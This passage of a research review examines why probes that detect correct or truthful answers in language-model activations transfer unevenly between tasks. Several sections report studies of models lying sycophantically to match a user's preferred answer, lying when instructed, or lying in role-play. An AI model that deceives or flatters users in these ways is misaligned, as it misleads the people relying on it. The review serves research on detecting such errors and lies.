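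Correctness probes also provide evidence against a simple link between narrow topics and poor transfer. In the experiments of Orgad and colleagues, the dataset on film roles covers a single subject, yet probes transfer well between it and other factual datasets. In a less direct counterexample, the self-judgement probes of Kumaran and colleagues transfer better when trained on MNLI, whose questions are all of one type, than when trained on TriviaQA.

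Shortcut cues could still explain these cases. Film questions may contain a cue that also works in TriviaQA, such as how famous the subject is, and TriviaQA may contain a cue to self-judgement that MNLI lacks. But the explanation can fit any result if researchers assume a shared cue whenever transfer works and an unshared one whenever it fails. They can test it only if they specify the cue before measuring transfer, as von Klinski and colleagues did with brackets.

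Researchers could run a similar test on answer-correctness probes by planting a cue in TriviaQA. They would make two training sets of equal size, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One would be a random sample. In the other, most right answers would come from questions about sport and most wrong ones from questions about history. If a probe trained on the second set learns this cue, its in-domain score should rise and its score on the random sample should fall. A probe trained on the random sample should do about equally well on both sets, provided the questions are otherwise similar. To test variety separately, the researchers could use fewer topics while keeping the share of right answers the same in each, so that no topic becomes a cue.

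## The explanation from the task: correctness is signalled differently in different tasks

A probe can also fail on another dataset even if it has learned a real sign of correctness. Naming the author of a novel and adding up a bill are different processes that go wrong in different ways. If a model's activations indicate mistakes differently in the two tasks, a probe trained on one may rely on a sign that does not exist in the other.

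Orgad and colleagues describe the truthfulness information in activations as "skill-specific" and conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Their probes do no better than a logit baseline when transferred between tasks that need different skills.

One such baseline takes the lowest of the model's output scores for the tokens of the exact answer, on the assumption that the model is unsure if even one of them was improbable. On Math, this baseline has an AUROC of 0.71 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.89 for the instruction-tuned Llama. A trivia probe that scored 0.70 on Mistral's Math answers would be well above chance but no better than this baseline. That result would give no reason to believe in a shared correctness signal beyond confidence. It would not prove that the probe relies on confidence, however, because two methods with the same AUROC can rank different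 answers correctly.

### Probe directions for seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, that models probably have several "geometries of truth" and that these are irreconcilable.

They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini on seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD come with a passage to read, BioASQ is biomedical, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic word problems. Another language model graded the answers. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the marker that ends the answer, or at the token before it.

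Transfer worked among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not between these datasets and BioASQ or the two arithmetic datasets. In contrast, Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA probe transferred well to BioASQ, possibly because they kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.

Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transfer well to each other, was above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer performance, so it accounts for 35% of the variation. It can't explain why training on dataset A and testing on B differs from the reverse, because it is the same in both cases.

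"Orthogonal" is also too strong for cosines below 0.5. The Qwen activations contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions of that length would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would be substantial overlap. A small cosine doesn't guarantee failure either, since the self-judgement probes of Kumaran and colleagues transferred at 0.934 with a cosine of 0.132. Azizian and colleagues also found that sparse probes for different tasks select mostly different activation numbers, with an overlap below 15% for most pairs. But these probes, like the sparse probes of Cavus and colleagues, may select different numbers that carry the same information.

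In a more direct test, Azizian and colleagues used the seventh task's own labels to find the weighted sum of the other six probes' directions that best separated its right and wrong answers. This combination still did worse than the seventh task's own probe, and so did a probe trained on the other six tasks together. Each task therefore seems to have some signal of its own. The result doesn't rule out a shared signal too, because a combination can do worse than the best probe and still work fairly well.

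### What a one-way result requires

The main objection to this explanation is that separate signals alone don't explain the asymmetry. If trivia and arithmetic shared no signal of correctness, a probe trained on either would fail on the other. One-way transfer requires a shared signal that only one of the probes uses.

Suppose that confidence predicts correctness in both task A (trivia) and task B (arithmetic), but B also has a stronger signal that A lacks. For example, the model might in effect repeat the calculation while processing its answer, and its activations would then indicate whether the two results agree. Trivia questions have nothing to recalculate, so this signal is unrelated to correctness there.

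Let right and wrong answers differ by 1.5 standard deviations on confidence in both tasks, and by 3 on the check in B only. The one-way result then arises as follows:

1. In A, only confidence is useful, so the A probe gives it all the weight and scores 0.856 in-domain.
2. Confidence separates B's answers equally well, so the A probe also scores 0.856 on B.
3. In B, the check is the better signal. If it is independent of confidence, the best probe gives it twice the weight of confidence.
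4. On A, the weight on the check only adds noise, and the B probe scores 0.682.

The gap grows if confidence is redundant in B. A model may be more confident when its two calculations agree, so confidence may add nothing once the check is known. In this example, that happens when the correlation between confidence and the check is 0.5 within each class of B's answers. The best B probe then gives confidence a weight of zero and scores 0.5 on A.

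| | A in-domain | B in-domain | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check independent of confidence** | 0.856 | 0.991 | 0.856 | 0.682 |
| **Confidence redundant in B** | 0.856 | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.500 |
| **Nothing shared between tasks** | 0.856 | 0.983 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The second row requires the check and confidence to be correlated in B but not in A. If they were correlated the same way in A, the best A probe would use the check to remove noise from confidence, and its score on B would drop to 0.5. In practice, the usual penalty on large weights tends to spread weight over correlated signals, so a real B probe would probably keep some weight on confidence and score between 0.5 and 0.682.

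The mathematics is the same for a check as for a shortcut cue, so two transfer scores cannot distinguish them. Unlike a cue, the check really does indicate correctness in B, so it should keep working on arithmetic problems that are about other subjects or worded differently. Training on problems varied enough to remove a cue from the probe would therefore not remove the check.

### How hard the question looks

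The shared signal may be how likely the model is to answer correctly, judged from the question alone. The question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues can use only this signal. Across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia scored 0.732 to 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.782 to 0.858 on simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but only 0.499 to 0.601 on GSM8K.

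Transfer therefore depends on the kind of mathematics. In five of the six models, the trivia probe did better on simple arithmetic than on unseen trivia. The wording of the questions does not explain this, because a classifier trained on numerical representations of the question text scored 0.759 to 0.852 on trivia but 0.337 to 0.528 on simple arithmetic.

The trivia direction seems to measure confidence. Questions that a model answers with "I don't know" fall at the low end, below those it tries to answer and gets wrong. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral answers correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein score highest, while those about lesser-known actors and film-makers score low.

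It is less clear why this measure fails on GSM8K. Even with the best layer for GSM8K, the trivia probe's scores rise only to between 0.548 and 0.678. Probes trained on GSM8K reach accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for trivia-trained probes, so the questions contain a signal that the trivia probe misses. These are apparently balanced accuracies, because the trivia probes score almost exactly 0.50 on models with very different success rates.

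GSM8K problems take several steps, and whether the model makes a mistake at one of those steps may have little to do with how familiar the question looks. If so, confidence before the answer cannot be the signal that trivia and longer word problems share, and any shared signal would have to develop while the model writes its answer.

### Self-judgement and actual correctness

Another candidate is the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu tested whether this judgement and actual correctness each transfer between mathematics and questions about film actors.

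Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For each question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it was correct. Lu used the pair only if both judgements were confident, with a probability of Yes of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The answers then fall into four groups, each with its own average activation μ:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
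|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | μ_CE | μ_CR |
| **Wrong answer** | μ_WE | μ_WR |

Lu computed one direction for self-judgement and one for correctness:

d_self = ½ [ (μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR) ]

d_correct = ½ [ (μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR) ]

The first compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares right with wrong answers while holding the model's judgement fixed. They add up to μ_CE − μ_WR, the difference between right answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects, so an ordinary probe can easily mix the two.

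The tests use only the conflict set, the rejected correct answers and the endorsed wrong ones, which the two directions should rank in opposite orders. These are the AUROC scores for each direction's intended ranking, averaged over the middle and later layers:

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
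| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transfers above chance in all eight tests, while the correctness direction scores below chance in all of them. The correctness direction therefore tends to rank wrong answers the model endorses above correct ones it rejects. The same pattern appeared when Lu applied the directions to MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where the self-judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487.

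Self-judgement is therefore a good candidate for the shared signal, but it also transfers asymmetrically. Transfer from mathematics to films is better than the reverse by 0.251 in Llama, 0.152 in OLMo and 0.080 in the smaller Qwen model, but worse by 0.073 in the larger Qwen model. The 95% intervals of the two scores do not overlap in any model, so the gaps are unlikely to be noise. The direction in the first three models is the opposite of the one Orgad and colleagues noticed, in which a factual dataset transfers to a mathematical one.

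The evidence for a separate correctness signal in each task is weak. On held-out questions from the same domain, the correctness direction scored 0.219 to 0.483 in seven of eight cases. It worked only for Llama on mathematics, where it was about as good as the self-judgement direction. A check specific to arithmetic would produce such an exception, but the other three models should then show it too.

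Two features of the design may hide such a check. First, if a model uses the check when it judges its answer, it would usually reject answers that fail, so the conflict set would mostly contain cases where the check was wrong or absent. Second, dividing answers only into endorsed and rejected ignores how strongly the model endorses them. If it endorses its correct answers more strongly than its wrong ones, the correctness direction still contains some self-judgement, which would help explain its below-chance scores.

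### Different kinds of error

Models may also make different kinds of error on different tasks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeats from errors that vary. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's usual answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They then trained small neural-network probes on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, using equal numbers of each kind of error.

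Probes detect repeated errors less well than varying ones. They scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower on repeated errors when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.08 to 0.18 lower under transfer. A model is usually confident in an answer it always gives, so confidence cannot separate these errors well from correct answers. The logit baseline also dropped to between 0.457 and 0.633 on repeated errors.

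Tan and colleagues report both transfer directions:

| Model | Repeated errors, TriviaQA to SciQ | Repeated errors, SciQ to TriviaQA | Varying errors, TriviaQA to SciQ | Varying errors, SciQ to TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.740 | 0.908 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.903 | 0.917 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.777 | 0.693 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

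Seven of the eight gaps are below 0.05, and the largest is 0.084. The transferred probes also beat the logit baseline in 15 of the 16 tests. Both results fit the skill-specific view, because TriviaQA and SciQ both test factual knowledge. Tan and colleagues may also have removed one cause of direction gaps by selecting the same kind of error in both datasets.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate errors a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors it makes despite knowing the fact. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They assumed that a model knew the fact if all six answers were right and lacked it if all six were wrong. They then changed the prompt, such as by adding typos or an instruction to be truthful. With the changed prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly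 all six times. In one case, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

To test the distinction, Simhi and colleagues added to the model's activations a vector that pushes it towards correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made even though it had the fact, but only 5% to 7% of the errors it made because it lacked the fact. This result supports the distinction, because the vector has little to bring out when the model doesn't have the fact.

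Probes that separate correct answers from errors a model makes despite knowing the answer transfer well between prompts. With Llama on TriviaQA, they lose less than 5 percentage points, even though different prompts cause errors on different questions. This kind of error therefore seems to have a stable signal within a dataset. But the experiment keeps the task the same and does not test whether probes trained on errors from ignorance detect errors made despite knowledge.

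If errors from ignorance and slips have different signals, transfer can work in only one direction without any special check. Suppose half of dataset A's errors come from ignorance and half are slips, while all of B's errors are slips. A probe trained on A can learn both signals and work on B, but a probe trained on B learns only to detect slips. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so a B probe that scores 0.9 on slips and 0.5 on errors from ignorance scores 0.70 on A.

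The mix of errors varies between datasets. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, models got all six answers wrong on about 30% of TriviaQA questions but on 60% to 64% of those in Natural Questions. The mix also varies with model size. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors become much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, up to 72 billion parameters, while repeated errors stay about as common or increase slightly. The gap between transfer directions measured in small models may therefore change in larger ones, even on the same datasets.

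### Trivia and mathematics

The task explanation predicts that a probe transfers better from the task that has only the shared signal to the task that also has its own check. To apply this to TriviaQA and Math, we need to know which of them has more signal beyond confidence. Orgad and colleagues provide several in-domain scores that help to answer this:

| | TriviaQA, Mistral | Math, Mistral | TriviaQA, Llama | Math, Llama |
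|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest output score in the answer** | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| **Asking the model if the answer is true** | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| **Probe at the end of the question** | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| **Probe at the exact answer token** | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probes do slightly worse on Math than on TriviaQA before the answer, but clearly better at the answer token. The improvement is 0.20 and 0.23 on Math, compared with 0.09 and 0.06 on TriviaQA, so the answer itself adds much more information in arithmetic. The model's judgement of its own answer predicts correctness poorly on Math, so the Math probe is probably not just detecting that judgement. The probe's advantage over the logit baseline is also larger on Math in both models.

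These scores suggest that Math is the task with its own check. If so, the explanation predicts better transfer from trivia to mathematics than the reverse, which is the direction Orgad and colleagues noticed.

The normal model gives a rough size for the gap. Let a be the normal quantile of a task's logit baseline and q the normal quantile of its in-domain probe score. If confidence is the only shared signal, and everything else that a probe uses is independent of confidence and useful only in its own task, then

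AUROC(A→B) = Φ( a_A · a_B / q_A )

The ratio a_A/q_A is the share of the A probe that depends on confidence, and a_B is how well confidence predicts correctness in B. For Mistral, the formula gives 0.64 from TriviaQA to Math and 0.60 from Math to TriviaQA, a gap of 0.04. For Llama, it gives 0.85 and 0.73, a gap of 0.12. Both predicted scores on Math are below the Math logit baseline, which fits the finding that transfer between skills does no better than that baseline. If the check made confidence redundant in Math, the Math probe could fall to 0.5 on TriviaQA, and the gaps would grow to 0.14 for Mistral and 0.35 for Llama.

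This agreement only modestly supports the explanation, because math also has the higher in-domain scores in both models, so separability predicts the same direction. The observation is also uncertain, because the layer and the folding of scores could have changed the sign of the gap. Azizian and colleagues found arithmetic isolated from factual questions and mention no one-way link. However, their probes use the end of the answer, where the arithmetic signal may be weaker. In Orgad and colleagues' data, a Math probe scores 0.74 and 0.82 at the last generated token, well below its scores at the exact answer token.

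### Features that mean the same in every task

If task-specific checks cause the gaps, probes that cannot use them should transfer more evenly. *TriLens* comes close to testing this. Its detector uses the entropy of next-token probabilities at every layer rather than the activations themselves. It gets these probabilities by applying the model's final output step to each layer's intermediate results. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many, so it measures uncertainty in the same way whether the token is a name or a number.

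The detector records three entropies per layer: one for the attention output, one for the feedforward output and one for the hidden state. This gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer, depending on the model. The table compares it with two other detectors on the same four question-answering datasets:

| Detector input | Mean in-domain AUROC | Mean transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Entropies** | 0.907 | 0.848 |
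| **Statistics of changes between layers** | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| **Hidden states** | 0.778 | 0.678 |

The entropy detector's score drops by 0.059 under transfer, compared with 0.100 for the detector that uses hidden states. All of its transfer scores are above 0.79, so none of its direction gaps can exceed 0.21. Cavus and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues each found some larger gaps, but they used other models and datasets, so the comparison is loose.

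The entropy detector's higher in-domain score does not fit the idea that hidden states contain valuable checks that entropy misses. If they did, a detector restricted to entropy should do worse in-domain, even if it transferred better. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, which makes overfitting easier and probably explains the result. The advantage of entropy may therefore come from its small number of inputs as well as from its constant meaning across tasks.

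None of the four datasets contains mathematics, so an arithmetic check has little opportunity to appear in them. Training entropy and hidden-state probes on both trivia and arithmetic would be more informative. If the arithmetic check causes the gap, the gap should appear with hidden-state probes, while only the part due to separability should appear with entropy probes. This assumes that the check doesn't affect entropy, which may be false, since a model that detects a mistake in its calculation may also become less certain about the next token.

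## Where the explanations disagree, and the evidence on each point

Differences in separability, shortcut cues and task-specific checks can all make transfer from TriviaQA to Math better than the reverse, so the direction of the gap is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The explanations differ on what a failed probe has missed, how low its score can fall, and whether the gap should reappear in another model.

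### A missing signal or one the probe missed

When a probe trained on Math fails on TriviaQA, the two datasets may have no signal of correctness in common, or they may share one that the Math probe doesn't use. If a probe trained on TriviaQA works on Math, the second explanation is right, because transfer requires a shared signal. If transfer fails in both directions, either explanation is still possible.

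Ying and colleagues found such failures. Four of their five truth types contain about 1,200 statements each, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote in true and false versions, such as "Peter Pan can fly" and "Peter Pan cannot fly". The fifth, ethical truth, consists of 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each judged wrong or not wrong.

To study sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, the prompt included a biography of an expert user and the user's preferred answer. The model switched to that answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each switch with a control that had the same question and biography, in which the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

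Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies in the data for expectation-inverted lying, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest.

Probes trained on one truth type transfer well to the other four, but existing probes score only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Probes trained on either kind of lying also fail on the truth types. Yet one probe trained on all the domains together does about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on single domains failed to find it.

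Joint training is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it looks, because a probe can succeed by adding up unrelated signals. Suppose seven domains had separate signals, each with an AUROC of 0.98 in its own domain, and a probe weighted them equally. If every signal varied equally in every domain, six of the seven would add only noise in any one domain, and AUROC would drop to 0.78. With two domains, it would drop only to 0.93. A sum of separate signals could therefore explain the joint probe's strong performance only if those signals were very strong or hardly varied outside their own domains.

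Leaving one domain out of the joint training is a stricter test, and the results are mixed. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Liu and colleagues' probes reached about 70% accuracy on held-out types of task. These results suggest that tasks share a signal, but that it covers only part of what each task's own probe can detect.

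Ying and colleagues also separated general from specific directions with Stratified INLP, their version of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a probe, deletes the part of every activation along the probe's direction, and trains a new probe on the rest, so each round gives a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. Stratified INLP uses all domains together in the first rounds, smaller groups of domains in later rounds, and one domain at a time in the last rounds.

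The first general direction's accuracy ranges from 85% on logical truths to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. Most of the directions from the last rounds work in their own domain and are near chance elsewhere. These domain-specific signals remained after the researchers had removed a lot of shared information, in the form of 14 shared directions according to the main text or 21 according to an appendix. They may also be shortcut cues. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a language model may contain spurious features, and this method can't distinguish such a feature from a real sign of, say, fictional truth.

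Their other method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the average activation the same for true and false statements while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types stayed near perfect in-domain, so they did not depend on the erased information. But some of their transfers now failed, and which ones failed depended on both the erased type and the training type.

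To describe this pattern, Ying and colleagues assume that each signal belongs to a particular group of domains. A probe's transfer score is then

score above chance (A→B) ≈ sum of r_A,g over all groups g that contain both A and B

Here r_A,g is how much the probe trained on A relies on the signals of group g. The best fit gives the most weight to signals shared by groups of three to six domains, and less to signals shared by all domains or found in only one.

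In this model, the direction gap is the sum of r_A,g − r_B,g, so it depends only on what each probe learns to use from its source dataset. The formula has no term for target separability. This matters little for these data, where all in-domain scores exceed 0.95, but it would matter for TriviaQA and BioASQ.

A probe can even miss a signal that is present in its own training dataset. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU answers. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on about 4,000 MMLU answers. So the MMLU activations contained the signal, but MMLU was a poor dataset for finding it.

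### At chance or below it

Noise can pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it. If the AUROC is below 0.5, the features the probe relies on must, on balance, be associated with wrong answers in the target dataset. In the normal model, w_A·δ_B is then negative.

A less separable target only brings the score closer to 0.5. The same happens when the probe relies on a shortcut cue that carries no information in the target, or on a check that exists only in the source task. A score clearly below 0.5 therefore suggests a cue whose relation to the label changes sign between the datasets.

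Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, express this with a formula for affirmative and negated statements:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vectors t_G and t_P are the general and sign-switching directions that Poulis and colleagues used to explain reversals in early layers.

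The difference between the true and false averages is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If a probe uses the affirmative difference as its weights, its average separation on negated statements is

4(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

A probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones if t_G is longer than t_P, falls to chance if they are equally long, and reverses its predictions if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement cancels t_P and leaves t_G. But a probe trained on negated statements has the same average separation on affirmative ones, so a sign-changing cue alone does not explain why transfer succeeds one way and fails the other.

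Reversals can also come from wording. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a text-only classifier on statements about cities and tested it on their negations, which keep each city-country pair but add "not" and flip the label. Its accuracy was 0.35, because the pairs it had memorised as true now appeared in false statements. A probe that scores below chance may likewise rely on something that has little to do with how the model represents truth.

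The expectation-inverted probe of Ying and colleagues scores about 0.28 on the five truth types. In its training data, the statements labelled honest are false but match what the user expects, so a probe could learn to detect falsehood or agreement with the user's expectation. On ordinary facts, where the true statement is also the expected one, the first would score near 0 and the second near 1. The score of 0.28 suggests a mixture in which detection of falsehood dominates. In that case, the cue that changes sign is factual truth, which counts as honest in one dataset and as lying in the other.

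As Jayabahu points out for a similar case, flipping the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe that detects correct answers with an AUROC of 0.28 detects false ones with an AUROC of 0.72. Its folded score, the kind Orgad and colleagues use, would also be 0.72, which would make this failure look like moderately good transfer.

A sign change doesn't explain the whole gap. If activations varied in the same way in both datasets, a probe trained on the truth types would also fall below chance on expectation-inverted lying. Such probes actually score about 0.55. The instruction to pretend may change how much the activations vary along each direction, or how strongly the model represents the truth of the statement.

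Answer-correctness probes give little sign of such reversals. In the large gaps that Cavus and colleagues found, the weaker direction still scores 0.626 and 0.646. These scores are consistent with a cue or check that adds noise, although a cue that changes sign could also lower a score without pushing it below 0.5. For TriviaQA and Math, folding the scores hides whether they originally fell below 0.5.

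### The data or the model

A gap caused by shortcut cues in the questions should persist in any model whose right and wrong answers fall on similar questions, while a gap caused by a task-specific check should depend on whether the model has that check, and so perhaps on the model's ability.

Ying and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with chat models, which developers train further to act as assistants. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethical truth score 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The further training seems to move sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood.

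This comparison shows that transfer depends on the model. Ying and colleagues chart the transfer scores for every base and chat model and report that transfer between sycophantic lying and the other truth types is better in the base models than in the chat models, but they do not compare the two directions. If transfer dropped equally in both directions, the gap between them would not change. The drop in chat models also depends on how the probes are fitted, because in two Qwen models it appears only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

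Bao and colleagues tested eight Llama models on the same data, training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated ones. Transfer succeeded on none of six topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. They count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient because 0.5 is chance level, and they did not test transfer in the reverse direction.

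The same trend appears in Marks and Tegmark's experiments with sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In Llama 2 13B, true and false sentences with "larger" separate in the opposite direction from those with "smaller". In the 70B model, both separate in the same direction. Larger models may therefore represent truth more abstractly, so some transfer failures seen in small models could disappear in larger ones.

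Two earlier results compare transfer asymmetry across models, and only one finds it consistent. In Lu's experiments, the self-judgement direction transfers better from mathematics to films than the reverse in three models, but worse in the fourth. *How Much is Left?* finds that the asymmetry between its counting tasks runs the same way in all three models it tested, as we would expect if a cue in the data causes it.

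For answer-correctness probes, the effects of the data and the model are also hard to separate, because the labels depend on which model answered the questions. Researchers could have one model answer the questions, grade those answers once, and record the activations of several models as they read them. With identical labels, any remaining difference in the transfer gap would come from the models. But this would test how the other models represent answers they were given, which may differ from how they represent their own mistakes.

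### One truth direction or several

One-way transfer cannot refute a universal truth direction, because the successful probe works on both datasets. It does show that not every set of labelled answers leads a probe to such a direction. It also doesn't establish that a universal direction exists. Trivia may share one signal with science questions and a different one with arithmetic, so probes could transfer between trivia and each of the other two even if no single signal is common to all three.

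Some probes transfer to topics very different from their training data, which supports the idea of a universal direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the 13B and 70B models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Bürger and colleagues left one topic at a time out of training and classified the statements on that topic with an average accuracy of 93.9%. Their method, which combines t_G with a direction for negation, was 93.8% accurate on 104 replies from role-play scenarios that sometimes gave the model an incentive to lie. Logistic regression was 79% accurate on the same replies, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the training method affects whether a probe learns a general direction.

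Bao and colleagues extended this to the model's own answers. They sampled 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each TriviaQA question and kept those that a probe trained on statements classified as true. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. Based on their figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so it detected something relevant but was a weak filter. They report no transfer from question answering back to statements.

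A model may develop such a direction because recognising whether earlier statements are true helps it predict later ones, provided that true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a linear direction. It is unclear whether the same process would produce one direction for many kinds of fact.

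The main objection is that most of this evidence concerns short, simple statements of well-known facts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes tend to get worse as rewording makes statements less predictable to the model, although negating statements changed neither their predictability nor the linear probes' scores. A direction that works only on familiar sentences would be of little use for detecting a model's own mistakes, many of which concern unfamiliar facts.

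The evidence for several directions is that probes fail to transfer between tasks that need different skills, as Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues found. Ying and colleagues reply that failed transfer shows only that a probe did not find a shared direction, and that a low ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Their reply answers the argument from probes trained on a single task, but it is weaker against Azizian and colleagues' test of a probe trained on six tasks. Even with this varied training data, the probe did worse on a seventh task than one trained on that task, which suggests that some of the signal is specific to each task.

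Ying and colleagues take a middle position, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They propose that general, specific and partly shared directions exist in the same model. Earlier results fit this hypothesis well. Bürger and colleagues, who argue for a general direction, could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both t_G and t_P, but the remaining direction did not work on other topics. They also claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

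The middle position is weak because it fits almost any transfer matrix. Researchers can attribute transfer to a general direction when it works and to a specific one when it fails. To test the hypothesis, they need to predict in advance which datasets share a direction. Erasure helps them do this for new probes. If two domains share a signal only through what a third domain also uses, erasing the third domain's signal should stop transfer between them.

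Even if a general direction exists, the model may not use it to produce answers. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along different directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, useful for detecting falsehoods but not part of how the model chooses its answers. The general direction also includes a sycophancy component, which may not suit factual questions.

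Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects when they asked models whether a given statement was true. They measured how much a shift along a truth direction changed the verdict. A score of 1 means that the shift made the model label false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In Llama 2 13B, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for changing true to false. A direction derived from probable and improbable text, with no true or false labels, still scored 0.70 and 0.54, so a direction can change a model's verdicts without being a good measure of truth.

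### An experiment on TriviaQA and Math

None of these studies tests the explanations against each other on the pair of datasets that raised the question. An experiment to do this could start with the two instruction-tuned models that Orgad and colleagues used, record activations at the exact answer token, and report unfolded AUROC in both transfer directions at every layer.

Each training and test set would contain 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers. Llama gets 89% of the Math problems right, so collecting the 2,000 wrong answers needed for Math would take about 18,000 problems, far more than the dataset contains. Researchers would have to write new problems or sample several answers to each existing one. With test sets of this size, the standard error of the gap would be at most about 0.02, not counting the variation from refitting the probes.

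The transfer ratios would then show how much of the gap can come from target separability. If the covariance-weighted cosine is the same in both directions, then with the in-domain scores that Orgad and colleagues report, separability could produce a gap of at most 0.07 in Mistral and 0.13 in Llama, and a larger gap would need another cause.

To test for shortcut cues, the researchers would train probes on versions of each dataset with different amounts of variety, such as one, four or sixteen topics for trivia and the same numbers of word problem types for Math. All versions would be the same size and have the same share of right answers in each topic. The researchers would also train a classifier on the wording alone, as in *How High Is 0.6?*. If that classifier showed the same gap in transfer, the cause would probably be in the text.

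Finally, a joint probe would train on 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each dataset. It would probably work on both whether or not they share a signal, since a probe can add two unrelated signals with little loss of accuracy. Testing it on a third task left out of training, such as translating words, would be more informative. If the probe works on both datasets but falls to chance on the third task, it has probably only added up separate signals.

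The explanations predict these outcomes:

| Explanation | Gap from TriviaQA to Math | Transfer ratios | Training on more varied Math problems | Joint probe compared with the Math probe on a third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | Close to zero | About equal | Little effect | About the same |
| **Test dataset** | Positive, within the limits above | About equal | Little effect | About the same |
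| **Training dataset** | Positive | Lower from Math to TriviaQA | Raises transfer to TriviaQA | Better, but the advantage shrinks as Math becomes more varied |
| **Task** | Positive | Lower from Math to TriviaQA | Little effect | Better, however varied Math is |

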